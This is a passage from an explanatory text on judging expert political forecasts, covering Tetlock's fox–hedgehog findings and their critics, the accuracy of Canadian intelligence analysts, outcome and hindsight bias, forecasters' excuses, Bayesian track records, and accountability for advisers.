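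Tetlock measured experts' thinking styles and accuracy but did not assign anyone a style, so something else about foxes might explain their success. The link between style and accuracy was significant at the 1% level, but he found the distinction by searching through many traits, which makes a chance finding more likely than that figure suggests.

Tetlock also tried to open some experts' minds by asking them to divide a question into detailed scenarios and give each a probability. For whether Canada would break up, the scenarios involved separatist election victories, referendum results and economic downturns. Experts' probabilities should have added up to 1, but they averaged 1.58, and the foxes' averaged 2.09. Even after the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were less accurate than before and no better than the hedgehogs'. The hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that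 didn't fit their theories, and their accuracy didn't improve. The result gives no support to the hope that prompting people to be more open-minded will make them more accurate. A fox's habits may still cause good forecasts, since imagining more possibilities is different from weighing them well.

In *When and why do hedgehogs and foxes differ?* (2010), the psychologist Frank Keil asked whether experts show the same tendencies when they explain, diagnose or perform a skill as when they predict, and whether some fields encourage one style. He thought that research could not yet answer either question. If some fields do encourage one style, part of the gap between foxes and hedgehogs could reflect differences between the fields.

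The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs. He argues that Tetlock mostly asked what would happen, whereas economists spend most of their time on conditional forecasts, or forecasts of what would happen under given conditions. For these, he says, a few firm principles keep an analyst from getting lost in detail. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not lower unemployment and would end in stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant economy). Friedman reasoned from one theory and foresaw a large change that more eclectic economists missed.

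Gardner and Tetlock reply that finding examples is much easier than keeping systematic score. A fair test would count the bold theorists who were wrong as well as Friedman, who is easy to pick out afterwards. The calibration figures also provide no evidence that hedgehogs are better at foreseeing rare upheavals. Outcomes that hedgehogs called impossible or nearly impossible happened twice as often as outcomes that foxes described that way. Tetlock's data provide much less evidence about the effects of policies. *Putting political experts to the test* (2010) points out that Tetlock could not have graded experts on those effects without knowing them himself. Hanson thinks researchers could score conditional forecasts, but they would need far more of them. Cochrane's hypothesis is therefore still open, and so is the question of whether Ruth or Omar better understands how companies would respond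 to the licensing rule.

Another defence is that a field needs both styles. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita collects facts from many experts about who wants what and how much influence each has, then feeds them into a single model based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. He calls the first step foxlike and the second hedgehog-like, and writes that the CIA and others credit such methods with about 90% accuracy. Hanson objects that the contest Bueno de Mesquita cites did not give a wide range of foxes a chance to match him.

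The accuracy of hedgehogs' combined forecasts is better evidence that they contribute something. Their average forecast beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's believes that public fear drives all legislation and gives the licensing bill a 50% chance. Averaged with Ruth's 5%, that gives 27.5%, close to Omar's 25%, because the two theories err in opposite directions and their errors partly cancel. If everyone in the office shared Ruth's theory, the average would still be about 5%.

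### Later tournaments

Mellers and colleagues tested thinking styles again in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years. Participants took tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and the researchers separately measured their position on the fox–hedgehog scale, their need for closure and their actively open-minded thinking. Need for closure is the wish to reach a conclusion quickly and avoid ambiguity. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to judge evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs and to accept that one may be wrong.

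The researchers expected all three to reflect a more general flexibility of mind. They name open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge among the key predictors, but do not single out the fox–hedgehog scale. This supports the general idea behind Tetlock's scale more than the scale itself. Haran, Ritov and Mellers had already found that actively open-minded people estimated uncertain quantities more accurately, in a task that did not involve defending political theories.

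Political knowledge predicted accuracy in this tournament, although education and experience had not among Tetlock's experts. The samples may explain the difference. The tournament required only a bachelor's degree, and Tetlock's undergraduates had done poorly, which suggested that knowledge helps non-specialists most.

Forecasters' habits, particularly how long they deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts, also predicted their accuracy. An employer can observe these habits directly, whereas questionnaires are easier to game. The blogger who adapted Tetlock's quiz admitted it was hard to answer without bias after learning that foxes do better.

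## Whether the comparison with simple baselines was fair

The average fox in Tetlock's study forecast less accurately than a rule that cautiously extrapolated each case's past. Some readers take results like this as proof that political expertise is nearly worthless. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Political experts did not clearly beat simple rules.
2. The questions covered what political experts claim to know.
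3. Therefore, political expertise adds little.

Critics have attacked both premises, though one commentator thinks the results justify an even harsher conclusion.

### Hard questions and easy guesses

The economist Bryan Caplan admires Tetlock's book but thinks it underestimates experts. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), a post on the blog Econlib, he points to Tetlock's rule of not bothering experts too often with "dumb" questions. A question looks dumb to experts when they all agree on the answer, so this rule removed the forecasts on which they would have done best. A commenter compared the remaining questions to bets on a point spread. Everyone expected the New England Patriots to beat the New York Jets, so the interesting bet was by how much.

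In a 2007 post on Econlib, Caplan adds that Tetlock's questions were too easy for the random-guessing "chimp". Someone guessing blindly at next year's economic growth could say 40%, but a blind guess among Tetlock's three sensible ranges is right about a third of the time.

The choice of questions can reverse the result. On Brier's 0-to-2 scale, the overconfident expert did worse than the chimp, scoring 0.76 against its 0.67. If the test also included an equal number of easy questions, on which she gave 98% to the right answer and 1% to each of the others, she would score almost zero on those and her average would fall to 0.38. The chimp would still score 0.67, so she would beat it without knowing any more than before.

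Caplan's argument weakens the claim that experts barely beat chance, but mostly doesn't affect the first premise, because it applies much less to the comparison with simple rules. A rule that predicts no change also gets dumb questions right, such as whether Switzerland will still be a democracy next year. And a rule that repeats last year's growth rate doesn't need anyone to narrow down the answers.

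Chance is a poor stand-in for an uninformed person. The only laypeople in Tetlock's study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did worse than the "chimp", a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability. Equal probabilities prevent the overconfidence that many people with little knowledge show.

Leaving out settled questions also affects the calibration results. Suppose experts call 100 contested events certain and 27 fail to happen. If the researcher adds 300 equally confident forecasts about settled matters, all correct, the failure rate drops from 27% to below 7%. Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident on questions where they lack consensus, but that Tetlock's results don't show overconfidence about their fields' core findings. Ministers usually want help with contested questions, so Tetlock's selection makes sense for judging the advice they get, though it makes less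 sense for judging everything experts know.

### Base rates that nobody knew at the time

Another objection is that a base rate computed with hindsight has an unfair advantage. A short calculation gives the size of this advantage. Let x̄ be the share of events that happened. A rule that gives every event the probability b has a Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, of

x̄(1 − x̄) + (b − x̄)²

Choosing the baseline forecast b with hindsight means setting it equal to x̄, the share of events that happened, which removes the last term, (b − x̄)². If past experience suggested that 10% of the events would happen and 15% did, hindsight improves the score by only 0.0025. If half of them did, the improvement is 0.16. Hindsight therefore helps little when events happen about as often as before and a great deal when their frequency changes sharply.

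*Judging Judgment* (2010), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, shows how sharply the accuracy of a "no change" forecast can fall. It takes about 100 countries' 1980 scores on a scale from autocracy to democracy and treats them as forecasts for every later year. On a scale of 0 to 100, these forecasts were off by an average of 8 points in 1981–1990, 26 in 1991–2000 and 29 in 2001–2008. Roughly three-quarters of the regimes changed over the whole period, so someone who predicted in 1980 that every regime would stay the same would have been wrong about most of them. "Predicting" change everywhere, after looking up the most common outcome, would have been wrong for only a quarter.

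The "no change" rule is very strong over a few years and much weaker over decades. Most of Tetlock's questions covered one to five years, so he compared experts with the rule over the periods when it is hardest to beat. Formal methods can also fail to beat it. Bueno de Mesquita describes how Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie tried to predict regime changes between 1950 and 1970 from statistics such as national income and newspaper circulation. Their method did no better than predicting no change every time. A forecaster who only matches this rule may still know a good deal about the countries involved.

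Still, forecasters could have looked up the past records that cautious extrapolation relied on, so hindsight does not account for the experts' poor performance. The first premise holds for forecasts a few years ahead.

### Changing the scoring

Tetlock expected experts to complain about their scores, and in the book he recalculated the scores with adjustments for difficulty, values and disputed outcomes. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* credits him with considering and refuting many alternative explanations, in a text with about 75 pages of technical appendices.

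The adjustment for difficulty compensates experts who faced less predictable events. This matters when two people have answered different questions, for example about Sweden and about Somalia. If an expert loses to a rule on the same questions, the adjustment cannot reverse the result, because the uncertainty term in the Brier score is the same for both.

Adjusting for values takes into account that some errors are worse than others. Suppose an analyst gives each of five countries a 40% chance of a coup, and one coup happens. She scores 0.20, where lower is better, the same as a rule that predicts no coups. If missing a coup counts twice as heavily as a false alarm, her score becomes 0.27 and the rule's becomes 0.40. She now beats the rule, and a government that fears surprise coups might consider that weighting fair.

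However, unequal penalties reward exaggeration. With this double penalty, a forecaster who believes the chance of a coup is 20% gets her best expected score by saying 33%. Gardner and Tetlock, in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), apply the same reasoning to hedgehogs, who sometimes foresee a dramatic event that everyone else missed but also raise many false alarms. Whether the successes are worth the false alarms is a value judgment.

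Experts may dispute an outcome by saying that the event almost happened or that the record is wrong. A researcher can respond by giving partial credit. An expert who gave 80% to an event that did not happen normally gets a squared error of 0.64. If the researcher codes the near miss as 0.25 instead of 0, the error falls to about 0.30. This is reasonable when a vote failed narrowly. It is unfair if experts can claim near misses only where they were wrong, because experts who were right may also have been lucky.

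### Whether experts claim to see the future

Bueno de Mesquita rejects the second premise. In his view, experts know an unusual number of facts about a subject, but their training doesn't teach them how to turn those facts into predictions. During the Cold War, liberals and conservatives knew the same facts about the superpowers' arsenals. Liberals predicted that the arms race would spiral out of control without treaties, while conservatives predicted that strong weapons and alliances would keep the peace. Their predictions differed because of their theories and, partly, their politics.

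Bueno de Mesquita also thinks that Tetlock recruited the wrong people. To predict whether China will loosen its controls on human rights, one could ask a specialist on Chinese history and culture, or somebody who studies why governments anywhere tighten or loosen such controls. He complains that Tetlock selected for knowledge of facts over knowledge of theory and method, so the study graded the personal hunches of area specialists. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he sells forecasts from his own model. But the distinction is useful, because weak results for country specialists don't tell us how well specialists in a general process would do.

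His argument is less convincing as a defence of the people Tetlock studied. They commented or advised on trends for a living, and advice about a trend nearly always implies a view of where it is heading. A country specialist who never learned to forecast still makes a forecast by telling a minister that the regime next door is about to fall. The second premise therefore fairly describes what experts offer their clients, even if universities teach them something else.

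The political scientist Paul Quirk argued in 2010 that Tetlock's methods severely underestimate the relevant information and sound advice that experts have in many areas of policy. He thought the main problem was that politicians seize on the most extreme expert opinions and overlook what experts broadly agree on. Two economists might disagree about whether a tariff will survive the next election but agree that shoppers will pay part of it. Tetlock left most questions on which experts agree out of his tests, so the tests can't settle whether Quirk is right. Experts can agree and still be wrong, so someone would have to test their shared beliefs separately.

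Zeljka Buturovic drew the opposite lesson in the same year. In *Putting political experts to the test*, she accepts that Tetlock could not have graded forecasts of a policy's effects, but notes that experts failed at what she considers much simpler tasks, such as predicting which broad range economic growth would fall into. She infers that putting such people in charge of policy would be worse than leaving it to dart-throwing chimps.

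We can infer from poor growth forecasts that economists are bad at predicting what a policy does only if predicting growth is a simpler version of the same task. Growth next year depends on many things, including oil prices, wars, harvests and the budget. An economist may be unable to foresee the price of oil and still know roughly how much a tax rise would reduce spending, because the oil price would affect the economy with or without the tax. Similarly, doctors may not be able to say which patient will have a heart attack, but they know from trials that a drug makes one less likely. Poor growth forecasts are a reason to want evidence before trusting economists about taxes, but they don't show that economists' judgments about taxes are worse than random guesses.

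### How well intelligence analysts forecast

Tetlock's experts answered a researcher's questions anonymously. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined how forecasters perform in their ordinary work. It used reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest were conditional forecasts or explanations of past events.

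In the internal versions of the reports, analysts gave most of their unconditional forecasts a probability on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division then coded the outcomes. After dropping ambiguous outcomes and some incomplete or team-written cases, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 forecasts to score.

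The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, with a calibration error of 0.016. Resolution was 0.182, about 76% of the maximum set by the uncertainty of 0.240, compared with roughly 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They tended to be underconfident, so Mandel and Barnes could improve calibration by moving the stated probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, for example by reading 75% as 90%. This reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but they chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts.

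The exclusions do not seem to explain the good result. When Mandel and Barnes put ambiguous outcomes back in with partial credit, the score rose to 0.090. When they instead added forecasts that used vague words such as "could" or "might", counting each as 50%, it rose to 0.097.

The analysts worked under very different conditions from Tetlock's experts:

| | Tetlock's experts | Canadian analysts |
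|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome | Often several years | Under a year for 96% of forecasts |
| Who chose the questions | The researcher | The analysts, in the course of writing reports |
| Who held them to account | Nobody, since forecasts were anonymous | Managers and government readers |
| Typical error | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |

Mandel and Barnes attribute much of the difference to accountability. Analysts have to defend each forecast to a manager, and often to colleagues, before a government reader sees it, so most forecasts were partly the work of a group. Analysts were most cautious on difficult and important questions, as we would expect if they feared having to explain an overstatement.

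In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) agree that accountability probably helped, but warn against comparing scores on questions that may differ in difficulty. The same weather forecaster can score much better in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests to them that many of the questions were easy. Coders had labelled 55% of the forecasts "harder", but the outcomes were already available when they did so, and Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" They also report that the best teams in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament had scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods, so short horizons probably account for part of the gap.

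Easy questions can't be the whole explanation. If just over half of the forecasts scored 0.01 or less, the others must have averaged about 0.14 or slightly more. Even with every badly wrong forecast included, that average is well below the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated the wording of 2,013 further forecasts into probabilities and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Skill was as high for the reports' most authoritative judgments as for forecasts in general, which Mandel and Barnes take as evidence that easy topics don't explain the results.

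Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with a fair baseline. A rule that always predicted the base rate, calculated in hindsight, would have scored 0.240 on the 2014 forecasts, more than three times the analysts' score (lower is better). But the analysts phrased some forecasts as things that would happen and others as things that would not, so "President X will be elected" and "President X will not be elected" both counted as events that could come true. The base rate therefore mixes very different kinds of claim, and a newspaper reader who knew that most countries don't start a war in any given six months could have beaten it. Mandel and Barnes did not report how a "no change" rule would have done on the same questions. Their study shows that the analysts forecast accurately, but not how much of that accuracy came from their expertise.

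It is also unclear whether other methods would do better. Tetlock and Mellers cite a newspaper report that the tournament's best methods outperformed the US intelligence community. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes a separate claim that an internal prediction market was more accurate than written intelligence reports. In that comparison, readers estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Their estimates closely matched their own forecasts, so the study may have measured the readers' opinions as much as the reports.

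### What the objections leave standing

Tetlock replied to the 2010 critics in the same journal issue, and by 2014 his claims were more modest than those many of his readers make. Tetlock and Mellers accept that the 2005 book did not show that analysts are miscalibrated beyond correction, but add that the Canadian study and the tournament did not show that analysts are typically well calibrated. The finding of overconfidence remains solid for experts who forecast contested events years ahead and are not held accountable for the results.

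The finding that specialisation adds little accuracy also holds up. Specialists and well-read outsiders faced the same kinds of questions and the same answer ranges, and neither had hindsight, so most of the complaints about baselines don't apply to this comparison. The finding has exceptions. The nuclear proliferation specialists beat the generalists, and in the Canadian study senior analysts discriminated somewhat better than junior ones (an area under the curve of 0.951 against 0.909). The claim that experts know nothing is much harder to defend, since it conflicts with both the undergraduates' results and the Canadian forecasts.

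We can learn little about conditional forecasts from this evidence. Gardner and Tetlock doubt that experts are better at them. One reason they give is that experts have shown no special skill at predicting changes of policy or regime, which are the usual conditions in such forecasts. But a person can know what a tax would do without knowing whether parliament will pass it. Their other reason is more persuasive. People often find a detailed story more likely than a simple one. They may rate a dam collapse that drowns many Californians as more probable than a mass drowning in California from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. An expert with a vivid story about how a law leads to its effects could easily overestimate the probability of those effects in the same way.

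Gardner and Tetlock still want someone to test conditional forecasts, but they explain that this is hard because governments rarely enact exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. When the prediction fails, the forecaster can say that the condition was never met, as experts in Tetlock's study did. The Canadian reports contained about 580 conditional forecasts, but the analysts attached no probabilities to them, and Mandel and Barnes did not score them.

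## Telling a good policy call from a lucky one

A decision is good if it made sense given what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. How it turns out also depends on luck. Suppose a regulator must choose between two inspection schemes that cost the same, and the best evidence suggests that the first has a 90% chance of working and the second 60%. Choosing the first is right, even though it will fail one time in ten. An official who picks the second on a whim has made a poor decision, even if the scheme works.

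People who evaluate advisers usually know how things turned out, and this tends to distort their verdict. Outcome bias means giving an outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of a decision's quality. Outcomes can be fair evidence. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) point out that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision. Outcomes also reveal the odds over a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals how many are red. The bias begins when an evaluator already has all the information the decision-maker had and still marks the decision down because it failed.

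### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey first gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions. In one, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in another. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect look smaller.

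A student might still have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, or had bungled the surgery. Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 people judge bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more. The outcome had a larger effect on these ratings, relative to the scale, than on ratings of the physician. Participants gave a man less credit for declining a bet when they learned that he would have won it. In another experiment, participants who were told that the physician did not perform the operation still predicted greater future competence after good outcomes, by about 3 points out of 100.

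The last experiment used 111 students from Baron's course on thinking and decision-making. Each imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one condition, the fellow student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing student had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck was a reason to switch, while the winning student switched after a red card, which was a reason to stay.

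In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, using an analysis plan they had published in advance. Each participant saw only one version of the case, as an evaluator would in real life.

| Decision | Scale | Average rating, good outcome | Average rating, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses surgery (1988) | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
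| Patient chooses surgery (1988) | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 (1988) | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician chooses surgery (2023) | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses surgery (2023) | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The 2023 differences are large, at 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. But Aiyer and colleagues tested only one medical scenario. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 work. Everyone in both studies knew the outcome when they rated the decision, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

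The two groups also differed on whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first participants, and seven said no, though those seven showed the bias anyway. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should not count, so most participants apparently saw nothing wrong with judging by results. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Telling evaluators about outcome bias may therefore not be enough, because some don't accept that it is a mistake and others accept this but still make it.

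Lewis and Simmons (2020) call the tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes pervasive and think it also affects people before they act. They found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Raising a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%, but an adviser who expects to look foolish if a bill fails may work harder on one that is already likely to pass.

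Evaluations of intelligence agencies can also change with events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reformers pressed US agencies to share more data, and critics faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a classified network that many agencies used. In 2010 a soldier copied thousands of documents from SIPRNet, and they reached WikiLeaks. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, remark that the CIA's refusal now looks prescient. The leak was some evidence about the risks of sharing, but a fair verdict on the CIA depends on what it knew about those risks when it refused.

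### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes people judge an event to have been more likely once they know it happened. Fischhoff reported this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, based on experiments from the 1970s. Participants were mostly unaware of it, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts similarly claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, though foxes did so less.

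Suppose an adviser tells a ministry that a voluntary safety agreement between AI developers has a 10% chance of collapsing within a year. The ministry relies on the agreement, and it collapses. An official who says that anybody could have seen it coming shows hindsight bias. Another official shows outcome bias if they accept that 10% was the right estimate and that relying on the agreement made sense at those odds, but still call the decision a blunder because the agreement collapsed. Baron and Hershey separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling everyone who judged the bypass operation that 8% of patients died.

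Writing forecasts down protects against hindsight bias, because an adviser can later point to the 10% she wrote in her memo. It protects much less against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants were given the probabilities and still judged decisions by their results.

### How experts explain away failed forecasts

Experts whose forecasts have failed often learn too little from the outcome. Tetlock uses the term "belief-system defences" for the arguments they use to explain away a failed prediction and keep the theory behind it.

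Imagine that Lena, a policy adviser, believes that public concern about AI will soon force governments to act. In January she gives an 85% chance that parliament will require outside audits of the most powerful AI models by 31 December. The year ends without such a law. She could defend herself in several ways that Tetlock heard from his experts:

- **Almost right.** "The bill lost by two votes. I had the politics right." Tetlock calls this the close-call defence.
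- **Right but early.** "Audits are coming. It will be next year instead."
- **An outside shock.** "A banking crisis took over the autumn session. Without it, the bill would have passed."
- **The right mistake to make.** "It was better for companies to prepare for a law that never came than to be caught out by one."

Any of these explanations might be true, but Lena can find one for almost any way the bill could fail, so no failure will ever count against her theory. Vague forecasts make it even easier to protect a theory, as Tetlock and colleagues note, because a forecaster who said only that audits "might" become law has no failure to explain.

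Tetlock studied these excuses by following experts after their forecasts had come due. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter he published in 2002, describes studies that tracked how experts reacted when events seemed to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. Both groups matter because, if experts sincerely believed that chance and bad timing decide most political events, those who had been right would say so about as often as those who had been wrong. But mainly the experts who had been wrong appealed to chance and timing. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 article on the subject "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Collins reports that experts commonly described their own failures as near misses, while almost nobody offered the same excuse to rivals who had predicted something that did not happen.

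Tetlock and colleagues write that experts with a high need for closure, mostly hedgehogs, were especially likely to resist admitting mistakes. According to Collins, forecasters who began the study thinking they were good at forecasting sounded by the end like radical sceptics about whether it has any value.

The pattern shows that experts as a group made excuses selectively, not that any particular excuse was false. Tetlock could check some of the excuses, though. Hedgehogs said that they had made the right mistake, but none of his scoring adjustments closed the gap between them and the foxes. Some hedgehogs also said that the questions covered too short a period, and that irreversible trends would eventually prove them right. But their theories predicted different outcomes, and a longer wait can't vindicate both an expert who expects markets to triumph everywhere and one who expects them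 to collapse.

### When an excuse is legitimate

Blaming a forecaster for one failed prediction can be unfair. Events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten, so a minister who dismissed every adviser after one such failure would regularly dismiss perfectly calibrated ones. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses it. Nobody can tell from that battle alone whether he judged badly or was unlucky. The usual solution is to check calibration across many such predictions.

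Events could also have turned out differently. If the audit bill failed by two votes because three supporters had the flu, Lena may still have understood parliament well. Researchers can allow for this openly, as Tetlock and colleagues did when they rescored nuclear forecasts against alternative histories and applied the same changes to every forecaster.

An excuse should count only if it would also have been available had the forecast succeeded, and the forecaster would have accepted it then. Otherwise it is special pleading. Lena can fairly ask for part of the credit after the two-vote defeat if she would have called herself nearly wrong, and asked for only part of the credit, had the bill passed by two votes. If she would have celebrated that result, she has to accept that her forecast was wrong.

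The outside shock passes the test if Lena named it in advance. She could have written in January that her forecast applied only if no financial crisis disrupted the session. A crisis would then cancel the forecast whatever parliament did, so she would get no credit if the bill passed anyway. The same rule applies when a warning leads people to prevent what it predicted. Tetlock and Mellers observe that actionable warning of the 2001 attacks would have prevented them, which would have made the warning look false. An adviser might predict that thieves will steal an AI model unless its developer improves security. If the developer does improve it, the forecast shouldn't count for or against her, even if thieves steal the model later.

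"Right but early" is harder to defend. Lena set the deadline herself, and the date helps make her claim useful to anyone planning a budget. If she wants another year, a colleague who correctly said "no law by December" must also lose credit if the law passes in March, and few forecasters would agree to that after being proved right.

"I made the right mistake" is a poor excuse for Lena's inflated probability, since she could have given an honest 40% and still told companies to prepare. If she exaggerated to get their attention, she should have to admit it whether or not the law passes.

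If an expert explains her failed predictions by saying that politics is too unpredictable, she can't consistently take credit for her successes, because they may have been luck.

### How much one call reveals

Suppose that good advisers make the right prediction 70% of the time and poor advisers 50% of the time, and that a new adviser is equally likely to be either. Her first prediction comes true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is good is now

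0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 58%

If it fails instead, the probability that the adviser is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. A single result therefore gives an employer who knows nothing else only a little information about the adviser.

A longer record is easier to follow in odds. The odds that the adviser is good start at 1 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

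| Record | Odds that the adviser is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 1.40 | 58% |
| 1 failure | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.99 | 50% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 2.30 | 70% |
| 5 successes | 5.38 | 84% |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.42 | 29% |

Three successes in five barely change the probability that an adviser is good. Five straight successes are fairly strong evidence, but good advisers manage them only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so an employer who requires a perfect record will reject most good advisers. If only one adviser in ten is good, even five straight successes raise the probability that an adviser is good to just 37%, because there are so many poor advisers who might have been lucky.

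The last two rows show how belief-system defences can distort a record. A poor adviser who makes ten predictions will typically get five right. If her employer accepts an excuse for each of the five failures and drops them, her record shows five successes and no failures, and the apparent probability that she is a good adviser rises from 29% to 84%.

This calculation assumes that the predictions are equally difficult and their results independent. Policy calls often violate both conditions. For example, five forecasts that all depended on the same election provide closer to one forecast's worth of evidence than five. The number of calls an adviser needs to show skill therefore depends on the kind of work.

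### Holding advisers to account for process or for results

An organisation can judge its advisers by how they reached their conclusions (process accountability) or by how those conclusions turned out (outcome accountability). In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock summarises his laboratory research as showing that some forms of accountability make people more thoughtful and self-critical, while others make them rigid and lead them to put their effort into defending what they have already said. Timing seems to matter, because after a decision an adviser has a position to protect. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that biases grow stronger when people have to answer for a decision they have already made.

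Blaming advisers for bad results can also change what they say without improving their judgment. Tetlock and Mellers describe two analysts who are equally good at telling stable regimes from unstable ones. The first, whose superiors have punished him for missing a revolution, warns about every doubtful country. The second, punished for a false alarm, warns about almost none. If their superiors now attack each of them for the opposite error, the two will swap habits without getting any better at recognising an unstable regime. Tetlock and Mellers call this accountability ping-pong. Their example is US intelligence, which was criticised for failing to piece together the warning signs before the 2001 attacks and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq's supposed weapons.

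Scoring many forecasts is a better form of outcome accountability because it can show whether an analyst knows which cases warrant a warning or merely warns more often. Forecasters in the US intelligence community's tournament knew that researchers would score them, and they were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues think the risk to the forecasters' reputations may be the reason. Tetlock's earlier experts were anonymous and overconfident, which fits this explanation. But the tournament also had different people, shorter-term questions and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accountability. Tetlock and Mellers call their estimate of how much intelligence agencies would gain from such scoring purely speculative.

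The evidence for reviewing the process is also indirect. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments by Sezer and others in which outcome bias shrank when evaluators had to consider the decision-maker's intentions before giving a verdict. This suggests that evaluators judge more fairly when they pay attention to reasoning, but it doesn't show that advisers become more accurate as a result.

A bad judge can look good under either outcome or process accountability. When only results count, she can get lucky, or choose easy questions and keep quiet about the hard ones. When only process counts, she can consult the right people, list the alternatives and write a careful memo, and still reach the conclusion she had before she started. Tetlock and Mellers warn that agencies under constant blame tend to build bureaucracies that do little except display their commitment to good analysis.

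Organisations can score the forecasts that have clear answers and have someone review the reasoning behind the rest. Baron and Hershey recommend re-examining failed decisions from the standpoint of the person who made them. The review would be better still if the reviewer read the original memo before learning what happened, and if it included some decisions that turned out well. Organisations usually don't investigate those, so a reckless adviser whose gambles have succeeded can go unnoticed for years.

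## The Kahneman–Klein conditions for trusting intuition

A minister whose adviser says a coalition is about to collapse usually has to decide whether to believe it before anyone can check, and often has no scored record of the adviser's earlier predictions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust in such a situation. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong and Klein had spent much of his studying people with accurate intuitions. After several years, they agreed on most of the substance.

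Kahneman's scepticism dated from his service in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well the man would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### How a fire commander decides

Klein's respect for intuition came from studying firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The researchers had expected commanders in a hurry to compare just two options, but officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of the 156, the officer recognised a familiar type of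 situation and took the usual action for it. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

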